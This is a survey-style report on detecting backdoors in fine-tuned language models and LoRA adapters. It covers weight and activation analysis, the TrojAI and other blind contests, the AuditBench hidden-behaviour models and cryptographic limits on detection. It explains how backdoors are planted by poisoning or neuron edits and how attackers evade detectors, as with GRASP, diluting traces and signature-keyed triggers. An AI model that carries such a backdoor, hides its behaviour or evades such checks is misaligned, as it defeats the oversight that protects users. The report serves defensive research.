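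On full fine-tunes, the gap between 46 and 40 could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On adapters the difference is clear, and it arose because the page's more informative table compares the last feed-forward layer. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so that layer was identical in both models and the table was empty. The other table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, but the reviewer flagged none of them.

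The simple script uses no language model and looks for a row where a new word enters a server address or path. It caught as many backdoored fine-tunes as GPT-6 Astra but raised more false alarms, and the difference in accuracy across all the main conditions was not statistically significant. So the accuracy comes mostly from the page. A language-model reviewer may still be more practical because it needs no threshold. When Bulut repeated a small version of the experiment on a Gemma model with a billion parameters, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. The script, using the threshold that had worked on the smaller model, flagged 17 of the 27 clean ones.

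Having clean fine-tunes for comparison seems to matter as much as the choice of reader. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the raw weights and tools for analysing them. It picked out the backdoored fine-tune in all 17 pairs when shown each one beside a clean fine-tune, but flagged only 2 of the 17 when shown one model at a time. It often missed a backdoor because it found the changed output but did not classify it as a backdoor without a trigger.

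Bulut's page shows what the model writes but not what triggers it. A method by Khilar, which Bulut discusses, finds a token of the trigger phrase by comparing the early matrices that process incoming text with those of clean fine-tunes. The two approaches could complement each other, because a tester could try the candidate trigger and check whether the suspicious word appears.

### Classifiers for adapters

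A LoRA adapter is convenient to inspect because its two thin matrices already represent the weight difference, so there is no need to find the right base model and subtract its weights. Developers can also build a detector by training many clean and many backdoored adapters, measuring each one, and fitting a formula that separates the two groups.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use five measurements in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They expect a backdoor to concentrate its change in a few strong patterns, because linking one trigger to one response is a simple task. The table compares two imaginary adapters, one with singular values of 2, 2, 2 and 2 and the other with 5, 1, 1 and 1.

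| Measurement | Formula | Even change | Concentrated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the largest pattern | σ₁ | 2 | 5 |
| Size of the whole change | √(Σσᵢ²) | 4 | 5.3 |
| Share of the largest pattern | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 25% | 62.5% |
| Entropy of the shares πᵢ = σᵢ / Σσᵢ | −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Kurtosis, which is high if a few entries are far larger than the rest | From the entries of ΔW | Depends on the entries | Depends on the entries |

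They take these measurements for four attention matrices in layer 21, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability that the adapter is backdoored. For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), they fitted it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each kind. It classified every test adapter correctly.

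Used alone, the overall size of the change ranked a backdoored adapter above a clean one only about 60 percent of the time, which agrees with the evidence from comparing copies with their base models. Kurtosis ranked them correctly 98 percent of the time for Llama but only 79 percent for Gemma, where entropy was the best single measurement. Because the useful measurements differ between model families, a detector for a new family needs a few hundred labelled adapters from that family.

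The detector's 100 percent accuracy is good evidence that it recognises new adapters made the same way as those it was trained on, but little evidence that it would detect other triggers or subtler responses. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5.8 percent. The larger problem is that the test closely resembled the training. Both used the same two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", at the same rates of poisoning. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets behind the clean training adapters, though from different samples. The attacker in these experiments also did nothing to avoid detection.

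Bulut also objects that, for most classifiers of this kind, a perfect score doesn't show whether the classifier has learned to recognise harm or just narrow rules. The clean examples perform ordinary tasks, and as far as Bulut knows, none contains a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A company might want an adapter that adds a legal notice whenever a customer mentions a refund. Like a backdoor, this adapter links one condition to one response, so a classifier whose clean examples all perform broad tasks might well flag it.

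Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also projected the strongest pattern of the Llama adapters onto the vocabulary and looked for the planted word, a form of "HACK", among the top 20 tokens. When 5 percent of the training examples contained the backdoor, the word ranked about fifth on average. At 3 percent it ranked about tenth, and at 1 percent it was usually missing from the top 20. Despite Bulut's 0 of 48, some adapters can therefore be read as words, at least when the planted response is always the same and the poisoning is strong. The full 20-number detector still caught the weakly poisoned adapters.

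Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier and much broader test in *PEFTGuard*. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, covering several base models, adapter types and tasks. The triggers were inserted words, sentence structures or writing styles. Their classifier uses the adapter's weights instead of a few summary numbers, and its accuracy was nearly 100 percent in most cases. It also recognised backdoors from kinds of attack, adapter types and adapter ranks that were missing from its training data, which answers part of the objection about recipes. Sun and colleagues don't list transfer to new base models.

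Sun and colleagues also tested the classifier against five attacks designed by someone who knows about it, and they report that it was highly robust to all of them. One attack added random noise to the adapter's weights, and the other four used the classifier's calculations to choose small changes that would mislead it. All five adjust an adapter after training. An attacker could instead train the backdoor from the start to resemble ordinary fine-tuning. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suspect that this would make the backdoor less effective, but they leave the question open.

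CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published on 16 November 2026, presents a two-stage scanner. According to Bulut's summary, the scanner first projects onto the vocabulary each direction that the fine-tuning writes, much as Bulut's page does. It then uses next-token probabilities to search for a trigger in the models this flags, which limits the compute-heavy search to a few models. A reviewer can check a candidate trigger by typing it in, whereas she has to take a classifier's score on trust.

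### Audits without the original

Sometimes the tester has only the suspicious file, because the declared base may be missing or false, or the developer may never have published it. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) investigated this case in *Lazare, veni foras*. They first showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, without any training. Benchmarks were little help in finding the edit, since an edited Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored close to the original on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

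GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. Each audit started afresh with one complete checkpoint and a two-hour limit. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model, but had no original for comparison and no hint about the trigger or where to look.

| Auditor and checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
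| GPT-6 Astra, 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 103 clean | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 103 clean | 2 (2%) | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were nearly always right when they labeled a checkpoint edited, but their other verdicts are harder to use. Astra never labeled a checkpoint clean, so a hub that required a clean verdict would have to reject all 217. A hub that accepted every checkpoint Astra didn't label edited would let through 31 backdoored ones. Opus almost always gave a clear answer, but it labeled 41 percent of the edited checkpoints clean, which might lead users to trust those checkpoints more than they did before the audit.

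Zeng and colleagues then turned the auditors' methods into fixed measurements that a script can repeat with little compute. For each neuron in the last feed-forward layer, the script calculates how unusual the size of its weights is compared with those of other neurons. Two such measurements flagged 91 percent of edited test checkpoints but also 32 percent of clean ones. The researchers based three more on their knowledge of the edit, such as whether a neuron's output points towards one particular token. A logistic regression using all five detected 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 percent).

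With 31 clean checkpoints, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 26 percent. The detection rate needs even more caution because the 114 edited checkpoints are variants of three base models, mostly made by changing the settings of a single procedure. Zeng and colleagues divided them at random between training and testing, so nearly every edited checkpoint in the test set would have had close variants in the training set. The researchers acknowledge that they evaluated the detector only on this family of edits. An attacker who knew the five measurements would have an obvious reason to choose a different kind of edit.

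Hidden changes would be easier to find with a trusted original. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs compare each model with its declared base, where an edit as narrow as theirs should stand out. Tanveer compared three modified versions of a small Llama model with their base: a directly edited backdoor, a backdoor trained through an adapter and a harmless adapter. A rule that looked for unusually large changes or concentrated patterns flagged all three. Their largest changes were 20.4, 14.6 and 14.1, on a scale where anything above 3 counted as unusual. The location of the changes didn't separate the trained backdoor from the harmless adapter either, since each changed 196 matrices. Only the direct edit stood out, because it changed just three.

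Tanveer also tried a small version of the leak test from *The Trigger in the Haystack* on the two backdoored models. The model trained on poisoned examples repeated the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 outputs but never produced the trigger. The model with edited weights produced neither, which is to be expected because an attacker who edits weights directly has no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. This is a good reason not to rely on a leak test alone.

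Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and searches the model's output for commands without running them. It can also use the original model if one is available. It combines this evidence to label the file backdoored, suspicious or clean. In one altered Phi-4-mini, it found a token that made the model output a command to open Notepad.

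In a test on 22 files, the scanner labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious". If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, the detection rate and the false positive rate are both 100 percent. If only "backdoored" counts, the scanner caught four of five with no false alarms, though 17 clean files are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 16 percent. These figures are optimistic because Tanveer adjusted the decision rule using some of the same files.

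The clean files failed because rare tokens also cause unusual activity in ordinary models. Tanveer presents the scanner as a way to gather evidence for an investigator. It has some value for that purpose, since it is easy to check whether a token makes a model output a request to open a program. If the scanner had been used to screen new models, it would have approved none of them. The backdoored file that it failed to identify was connected with GGUF and Ollama, the format and hub that people with laptops are most likely to use, but Tanveer did not establish whether that was the reason for the failure.

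### Reading activity instead of weights

Other methods run the model and examine its internal activity, without waiting for a harmful answer. Anthropic popularised a simple version in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers gave a backdoored model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activity h each time. The difference gives a direction d, and any later prompt x gets the score

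d · h(x).

The probe scored prompts that activated the backdoor much higher than others, separating the two groups almost perfectly. It works without the original model or an example of the trigger. However, it gives a warning only when the trigger appears, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show beforehand that a file is safe.

Later results make it less clear what the probe detects. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from Anthropic's questions and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activity along it. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The experiment tested removal, not detection, so the probe may still detect backdoors.

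Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, also found that a feature can detect a trigger reliably without reliably causing the triggered behavior. They studied models that switch to French or German after three Latin words, and used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to the trigger but not to ordinary translation requests. The best features scored 0.946 for both languages on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Activating a French feature made the model continue up to 95 percent of ordinary English prompts in French, but the figure for German was 7 percent.

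Antoun and colleagues used known triggers to choose the features. Their detection scores rose to 1.000 when the share of the autoencoder's training examples containing a trigger increased from 0.02 percent to about 1 percent. A recipient who doesn't know the trigger can't choose features this way or deliberately increase that share.

Comparing the model with its base can replace that knowledge. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan find the strongest directions in the difference between the two models' weights and monitor the fine-tuned model's activity along them. If fine-tuning added a backdoor, a prompt that triggers it should produce unusual activity along one of those directions. The tester needs the base model but no examples of the backdoor. As with Anthropic's probe, the warning comes when the trigger appears in a prompt.

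Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give the original and fine-tuned models the same text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and subtract one model's activations from the other's. When projected onto the vocabulary, the difference often contains words from the fine-tuning data. A language model given these differences could work out what the fine-tuning was about. The method can inspect a downloaded model before anyone uses it. However, it reveals only the subject of the training, which a backdoor hidden in a large amount of ordinary coding data may not change much. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing general text into the training data largely removed the traces, and an attacker could do this without knowing about the method.

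### Requirements and untested attackers

Most of these methods assume that the tester has something besides the file:

| Method | Trusted base | Backdoored examples | Clean examples | Attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut's weight page | Required | None | Dozens of fine-tunes of the same base | Not tested |
| Bulut's output comparison | Required | None | 31 fine-tunes of the same base | Not tested |
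| Adapter statistics of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Not required | 100 per model family | 400 per model family | Not tested |
| Classifier of Sun and colleagues | Not required | Large labelled collection | Large labelled collection | Five attacks on finished adapters |
| Language-model audits by Zeng and colleagues | Not required | None | None | Not tested |
| Five measurements of Zeng and colleagues | Not required | Dozens of edited checkpoints | Dozens of checkpoints | Not tested |
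| Tanveer's scanner | Optional | Used to adjust the rule | Used to adjust the rule | Not tested |
| Activity differences of Minder and colleagues | Required | None | None | General training data weakens the traces |

Knowing a method helps an attacker because most of these checks measure something the backdoor doesn't need. For example, a backdoor works just as well with neurons whose weights are of ordinary size, if the attacker can find another way to produce the same output. Bulut's reviewer has an additional weakness because it is a language model, and the supplier controls the weights that determine the words it reads. Bulut did not test whether a supplier could use those words to influence the verdict.

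The programmer has the base and lacks nearly everything else in the table. She could still run the output comparison on a few tasks of her own, which would be most useful if she couldn't repeat the stranger's conversion exactly. She would quantize the original as similarly as she can and compare the two models' probabilities on answers she knows to be good. Her copy is supposed to be a plain conversion, so the brief allows no change in behaviour. Rounding should move the probabilities slightly in no particular direction, so a wrong server name that becomes more likely in task after task would need an explanation. Without clean conversions for reference, though, she would have to judge for herself which differences are ordinary.

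## Blind contests in backdoor detection

Most results on recovering triggers and inspecting weights come from people who built both the detector and the backdoors it was tested on. Even an honest developer who knows that the trigger is a fixed phrase will tend to choose measurements and thresholds that suit fixed phrases. In a blind contest, one group plants the backdoors and another looks for them. The searchers don't know which test models contain a backdoor, and the organisers score their detectors on unreleased models.

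The largest contest of this kind was TrojAI, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The contest's premise was that the recipient has a finished model but cannot see how it was trained. In one of its scenarios, which is close to the programmer's, somebody downloads a model from Hugging Face, adds a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name.

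### Rounds, containers and withheld models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. In total, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from malware classifiers with a few layers to language models with nine billion parameters.

For most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set, with labels showing which models were clean, and kept the test and holdout sets on its own computers. A team submitted its detector as a container, a single file with all the software needed to run it. NIST ran the container on a virtual machine with no network access, and the detector gave each model a probability of being backdoored. The team saw the scores but never the test models, so it could not inspect a difficult model by hand.

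Teams could submit about twice a day, so a team could cheat by watching which changes raised its score and gradually fitting its detector to the test set. NIST kept a holdout set to expose this. When it examined a round from February 2021, detectors often did better on the training models than on the test models, but not much better on the test models than on the holdout models. The teams had overfitted their detectors to the training models, but apparently not to the test models.

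The scoring rule also affects which detector wins a contest. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, −log(probability given to the correct answer). A detector that gives a clean model a 99.9 percent chance of being backdoored receives a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 if it gives 90 percent. Teams therefore worked hard to make their detectors' probabilities less extreme. One team got the best cross-entropy in its round with a detector that output only 0 or 0.92, although another of its entries separated clean from backdoored models better. TrojAI later made AUC its main measure. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

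### From image classifiers to language models

The two dominant families of methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical patterns in the weights, usually with a classifier trained on labelled models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor, often by following gradients, which measure how small input changes affect the output. The table gives AUC for a simple weight classifier and for the best trigger inversion entry in six rounds.

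| Round | Labelled training models | Linear weight classifier | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | Not reported | 0.91 |
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 1,656 | Not reported | 0.95 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
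| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | Not reported | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. Weight analysis was much faster and did well on smaller models with good reference sets. It works less well on large models because a backdoor can spread over many spare weights, changing each very little.

Trigger inversion was slow at first. In one object detection round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising objects and searching only for polygonal patches. This restriction suited the contest because NIST's triggers for object detectors were polygons.

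The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 withheld models. If six had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating them perfectly from the other six, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a detector that finds six out of six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61 percent.

The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. NIST had trained each model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and the models memorised both. Given the word "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. Two different methods got perfect scores. SRI International's method looked for sequences that a model had memorised unusually well, and Purdue's method, BAIT, searched for the attacker's fixed response. BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at its first attempt, without any tuning. That result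 is better evidence for BAIT than its developers' own tests, though BAIT did much worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their models.

NIST then made the planted behaviour less rigid. In one later design, the model answers the user's question correctly and then drifts into advertising a related fictional product. The wording differs each time, so searching for one fixed answer should be less effective. The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The programme's first language-model round produced a perfect score, but its backdoors were easy, so the report's pessimism is understandable.

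### A line through the weights

The simple classifier in the table comes from Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They treat a whole model as one long list of weights, w₁, w₂, and so on, and calculate

P(backdoored) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ cₖwₖ)),

where b and the coefficients cₖ come from training on labelled models. A model can have millions of weights and a round only a few hundred models, so many sets of coefficients would fit the training models by luck. The method therefore discards most of the weights before it fits the formula:

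1. It subtracts the weights of the reference model from which the others were fine-tuned, and puts the weight arrays on a common scale.
2. It fits a separate classifier to each array and keeps the 25 arrays that best predict the labels of models left out of the fitting.
3. Within those arrays, it measures how well each single weight separates clean from backdoored models, and keeps the best 1,000.
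4. It fits the final formula to these 1,000 weights.

The method relies on every model in a round being a fine-tune of the same original. The 5,000th weight then has roughly the same function in all of them, so a small shift that recurs in the backdoored ones stands out. Weights don't correspond this way in models trained from different random starting weights.

Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights in each array by size. The arrays (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3). On traffic-sign classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. On one type of fine-tuned image classifier, it lowered AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because it threw away positions that were still informative.

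Labelled models from the same source also help because the classifier can learn from them which differences between such models are harmless. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 training models of the same architecture. In a text round with only about 23 per classifier, many classifiers did poorly.

The training models must also resemble the ones to be checked. In the object detection round of February 2023, NIST used different triggers and a different mix of models in the test set, and the classifier's AUC fell to 0.52. A new trigger does not always defeat a classifier, though. In a smaller experiment, one trained on one kind of trigger recognised another, with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00 after sorting. The programmer could train 50 versions of the coding model herself, half of them with backdoors, but she would have to guess how a stranger would have made their backdoor.

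### Generalisation and removal

NIST also tested the detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. Several that did well in their own round did poorly on the others. Over time, one group produced detectors that kept more of their accuracy on earlier rounds, so some of the specialisation was avoidable. Adapting detectors from images to text still took substantial new work, even when the underlying idea stayed the same.

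An analysis of the submissions found that many detectors still worked when the architecture or source dataset changed, but were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the kind of trigger. This is a serious weakness for checking files from a hub, because innocent developers routinely choose different training settings.

Clean models also caused problems for detectors. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. Flagging one is a false alarm if the goal is to detect tampering, but an attacker could still exploit the flaw.

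In its last year, TrojAI asked teams to remove backdoors instead of just finding them. It scored the repaired models by

fidelity = (S − S′)/S × A′/A,

where S and S′ are the backdoor's success rates before and after repair, and A and A′ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts the backdoor's success from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

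On image classifiers, an SRI method reached 0.94 by correcting the model's internal activity as it ran. On language models, the best entry on the leaderboard in the final report scored 0.52. The programme concluded that complete removal is unsolved, because a defender can weaken a backdoor but can't be certain it is gone. If the programmer finds a backdoor in her copy, discarding the file is safer than repairing it.

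### Working triggers and planted triggers

In other contests, the organisers told participants that a backdoor existed and asked them to find its trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge began in 2022 with image classifiers and moved to language models in 2023. The organisers of the 2023 edition hid 1,000 triggers in a single language model, and up to 26 teams looked for them, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a report on a later contest at the European Space Agency.

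The teams could examine the model and knew the exact harmful strings it had learned to produce, so they only had to find the phrases that triggered them. The organisers scored how often a submitted phrase produced its string and, separately, how closely it resembled the planted trigger, a measure they called recall.

Producing the strings was easy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by a participant, reports a success rate of 98.7 percent for the best run. That run's recall was only 0.167, while sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers scored 0.14 through accidental overlaps. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper on the contest, questions whether anyone can recover a planted trigger from the harmful output alone.

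A phrase that makes a model misbehave is weak evidence that somebody planted it. With enough searching, the programmer might find an odd string that makes her copy write an insecure function, but the same string might also work on the original. She can check by running it on both. The contest did not include that comparison. It also could not measure false alarms, because everyone knew that the model was poisoned.

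A similar contest used models that write code. Under its rules, reproduced in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), participants received a practice model with five known pairs of triggers and malicious outputs. The final models contained tens of secret triggers of at most ten tokens, but participants still received the code that each trigger produced, which a programmer checking a downloaded model would rarely know.

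*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which the organisers poisoned the safety training of several language models so that adding a secret string to any prompt made the model comply with harmful requests. Participants had to find a string that worked on any prompt. They knew that each model contained a backdoor and what it did, so they had a clear target for an automated search.

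Ordinary jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards even when nobody has tampered with the model, also make the results here harder to interpret. The TrojAI report notes that different models tend to share jailbreaks, whereas a planted trigger is specific to one model. A string that gets past the copy's safeguards but not the original's is therefore much more suspicious than one that works on both.

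### Naming a hidden behaviour

Some hidden changes have no trigger phrase or fixed output to recover. *AuditBench* provides 56 models for testing methods of detecting such changes. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked. The researchers vary which tools an auditing agent can use, so they can compare the tools on the same models.

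The difficulty of such an audit depends partly on how reliably the models show their behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models against two preregistered criteria. A model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to provoke it. It also had to exceed the unmodified Qwen3-14B by a margin whose 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 models passed.

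An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six models may have missed very little, so a raw success rate on these models partly measures how well the behaviours took hold. The study's own method, which brings out hidden behaviour by fine-tuning a limited number of parameters, worked on all seven models that passed. This doesn't show that it would work on models with fainter behaviours, which may be harder and more realistic cases.

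*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) separates collecting suspicious answers from understanding them. A language model acting as a blind auditor reads a finished transcript of a suspect model's answers to a set of questions. It has to describe the hidden behaviour in a sentence or two, or say that there is none. It can't ask further questions, and it is told that many behaviours appear only in particular tasks and can't show up in the answers.

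Under the instructions, the auditor must also commit to the most likely behaviour "even if the evidence is weak". This is reasonable for measuring how much information a transcript contains, but a hub that used the same instructions to screen models would risk flagging clean ones.

People have the same difficulty with pictures. In a 2024 contest described in the TrojAI report, entrants reconstructed 16 triggers hidden in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to recognise each reconstruction from eight options. For one entry, 92 percent recognised the reconstruction of a clownfish, but only 5 percent recognised that of elephant skin texture, which is worse than guessing. In both cases the software had found something that influenced the classifier, but a reviewer seeing the second picture would not have known what to warn users about.

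### Backdoors that the organisers did not choose

Blind testing stops developers from tailoring a detector to known answers, but the organisers still decide which backdoors to hide. They have practical reasons to prefer reliable ones, since a model whose trigger fails half the time makes a confusing test case. For the language-model round of April 2024, NIST accepted only models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time.

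TrojAI's evaluators later tried the four best detectors, all with perfect scores in that round, on 12 rejected models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, by contrast, most detectors lost less than 0.05 of AUC on weaker backdoors. The result from the 12 language models is worrying despite the small sample, because an attacker may not need a backdoor to work every time.

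Much of a detector's apparent accuracy also depended on how the organisers trained the models. In the same round, the evaluators trained simple classifiers to recognise the trigger from the language models' internal activity. The classifiers' average AUC was 0.998 when the harmful response had always come directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

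A real attacker can make such choices with the detectors in mind. One TrojAI team found that gradient-based searches succeed because a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around inputs that contain the trigger, which gives the search a broad target. The team then designed an attack called GRASP that narrows this target, and it evaded gradient-based detection without making the backdoor less effective.

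## Mathematical limits on detection

GRASP evades one family of detectors, but someone may yet build a detector that catches it. Attackers and defenders have answered each other this way for years, and no experiment can show whether defenders could ever win for good. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to prove that if certain mathematical problems are hard, some backdoors escape every practical detector, including those not yet invented.

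Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on any sample of past applications. But the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and it could sell this service to applicants.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with the attacker's procedure, which produces a backdoored model and a key. Both involve chance, so each can produce many different models. A detector D receives one model and either flags it or doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector,

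|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)| ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. The number n is the security parameter, which roughly sets the length of the key. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Cryptographers call the two kinds of model computationally indistinguishable.

For these backdoored models, every efficient detector has practically the same detection rate and false positive rate. If it flags 90 percent of the backdoored models, it also flags about 90 percent of the clean ones. A detector with unlimited time might do better by trying every key, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

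Whether a backdoor meets the definition depends on the detector's access to the model. A black-box detector can only give the model inputs and read its outputs, while a white-box detector also has the weights.

### Testers who can only ask questions

The black-box theorem applies to any model. The attacker adds a mechanism that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the mechanism determines the output. Otherwise, the original model produces it.

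The backdoored model and the original differ only on validly signed inputs. To find an input on which they differ, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature. A secure signature scheme makes forgery infeasible, so no efficient tester without the key can find such an input.

Ordinary testing fails for the same reason. A simpler version of the mechanism in the paper uses a checksum that a random input satisfies with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 100, a tester who tried a billion random inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years, on average, to find one that satisfies the checksum.

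Signatures also make the backdoor non-replicable, meaning someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't produce a new one. Blocking known triggers would achieve little, because the key holder can always make more.

The attacker needs control of the finished model but not of the training data. The only mathematical assumption is that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and secure signature schemes can be built from them.

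The theorem implies that even someone with the weights can't find a trigger, since that would still require forging a signature. But they might notice the mechanism that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, and realize that the model contains something odd.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it behaves identically but can't be changed by further training with gradient descent, the standard method. A recipient couldn't remove a backdoor from such a model by fine-tuning it, but the fine-tuning would have no effect at all, which would be a strong clue that something was wrong.

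### Inspectors who see the weights

The white-box theorems are much narrower. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this method on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that have a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction reverses the sign of every cosine. If two units contributed 1.6 and −0.3 before the move, they contribute −1.6 and 0.3 after it, so the total changes from 1.3 to −1.3 and the classification flips.

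A detector that could recognise the backdoored network could also distinguish the doctored random numbers from real ones. Earlier work had shown that an efficient method for doing this could be used to solve certain lattice problems, at least with a quantum computer. These problems involve finding short distances between points in a lattice, a regular grid, with hundreds of dimensions. If quantum computers cannot solve them efficiently, no efficient detector exists.

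A second construction covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its security depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

An auditor could verify every training step and still miss either backdoor unless she also controlled the random numbers used in training. The attacker triggers each backdoor by adding a fixed key to any input. But anyone who sees an input before and after this change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it to trigger the backdoor themselves.

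Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more basic weakness in the lattice version. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations that work better than the backdoor, so the hidden backdoor gives its creator no advantage over an ordinary attacker. How well the construction works in practice was still a research question in September 2026, when *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) investigated whether it behaves as described and how hard it is to build.

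### The assumptions in December 2026

The assumptions behind these theorems are unproven, and new algorithms could show that they are false. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

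This changes little for the signature backdoor. If an attacker used a broken signature scheme, other people could trigger the backdoor too. But the theorem holds for any scheme that remains secure, and breaking some schemes would not show that one-way functions don't exist.

The lattice assumption also appears to hold, although the evidence is indirect. Some of NIST's post-quantum standards depend on lattice problems, so a fast method for finding short vectors in every lattice would probably threaten them too. But the theorem assumes that general lattice problems are hard in the worst case, which is different from assuming that a particular standard is secure. The companies also mention separate Anthropic papers on lattice cryptography, which they describe as unrelated to the new weaknesses, so their announcement doesn't establish whether the lattice assumption holds. The announcement provides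 no evidence for or against the planted clique assumption.

If an assumption were false, the proof that relies on it would no longer hold, but that alone would not give defenders a useful detector for real models.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

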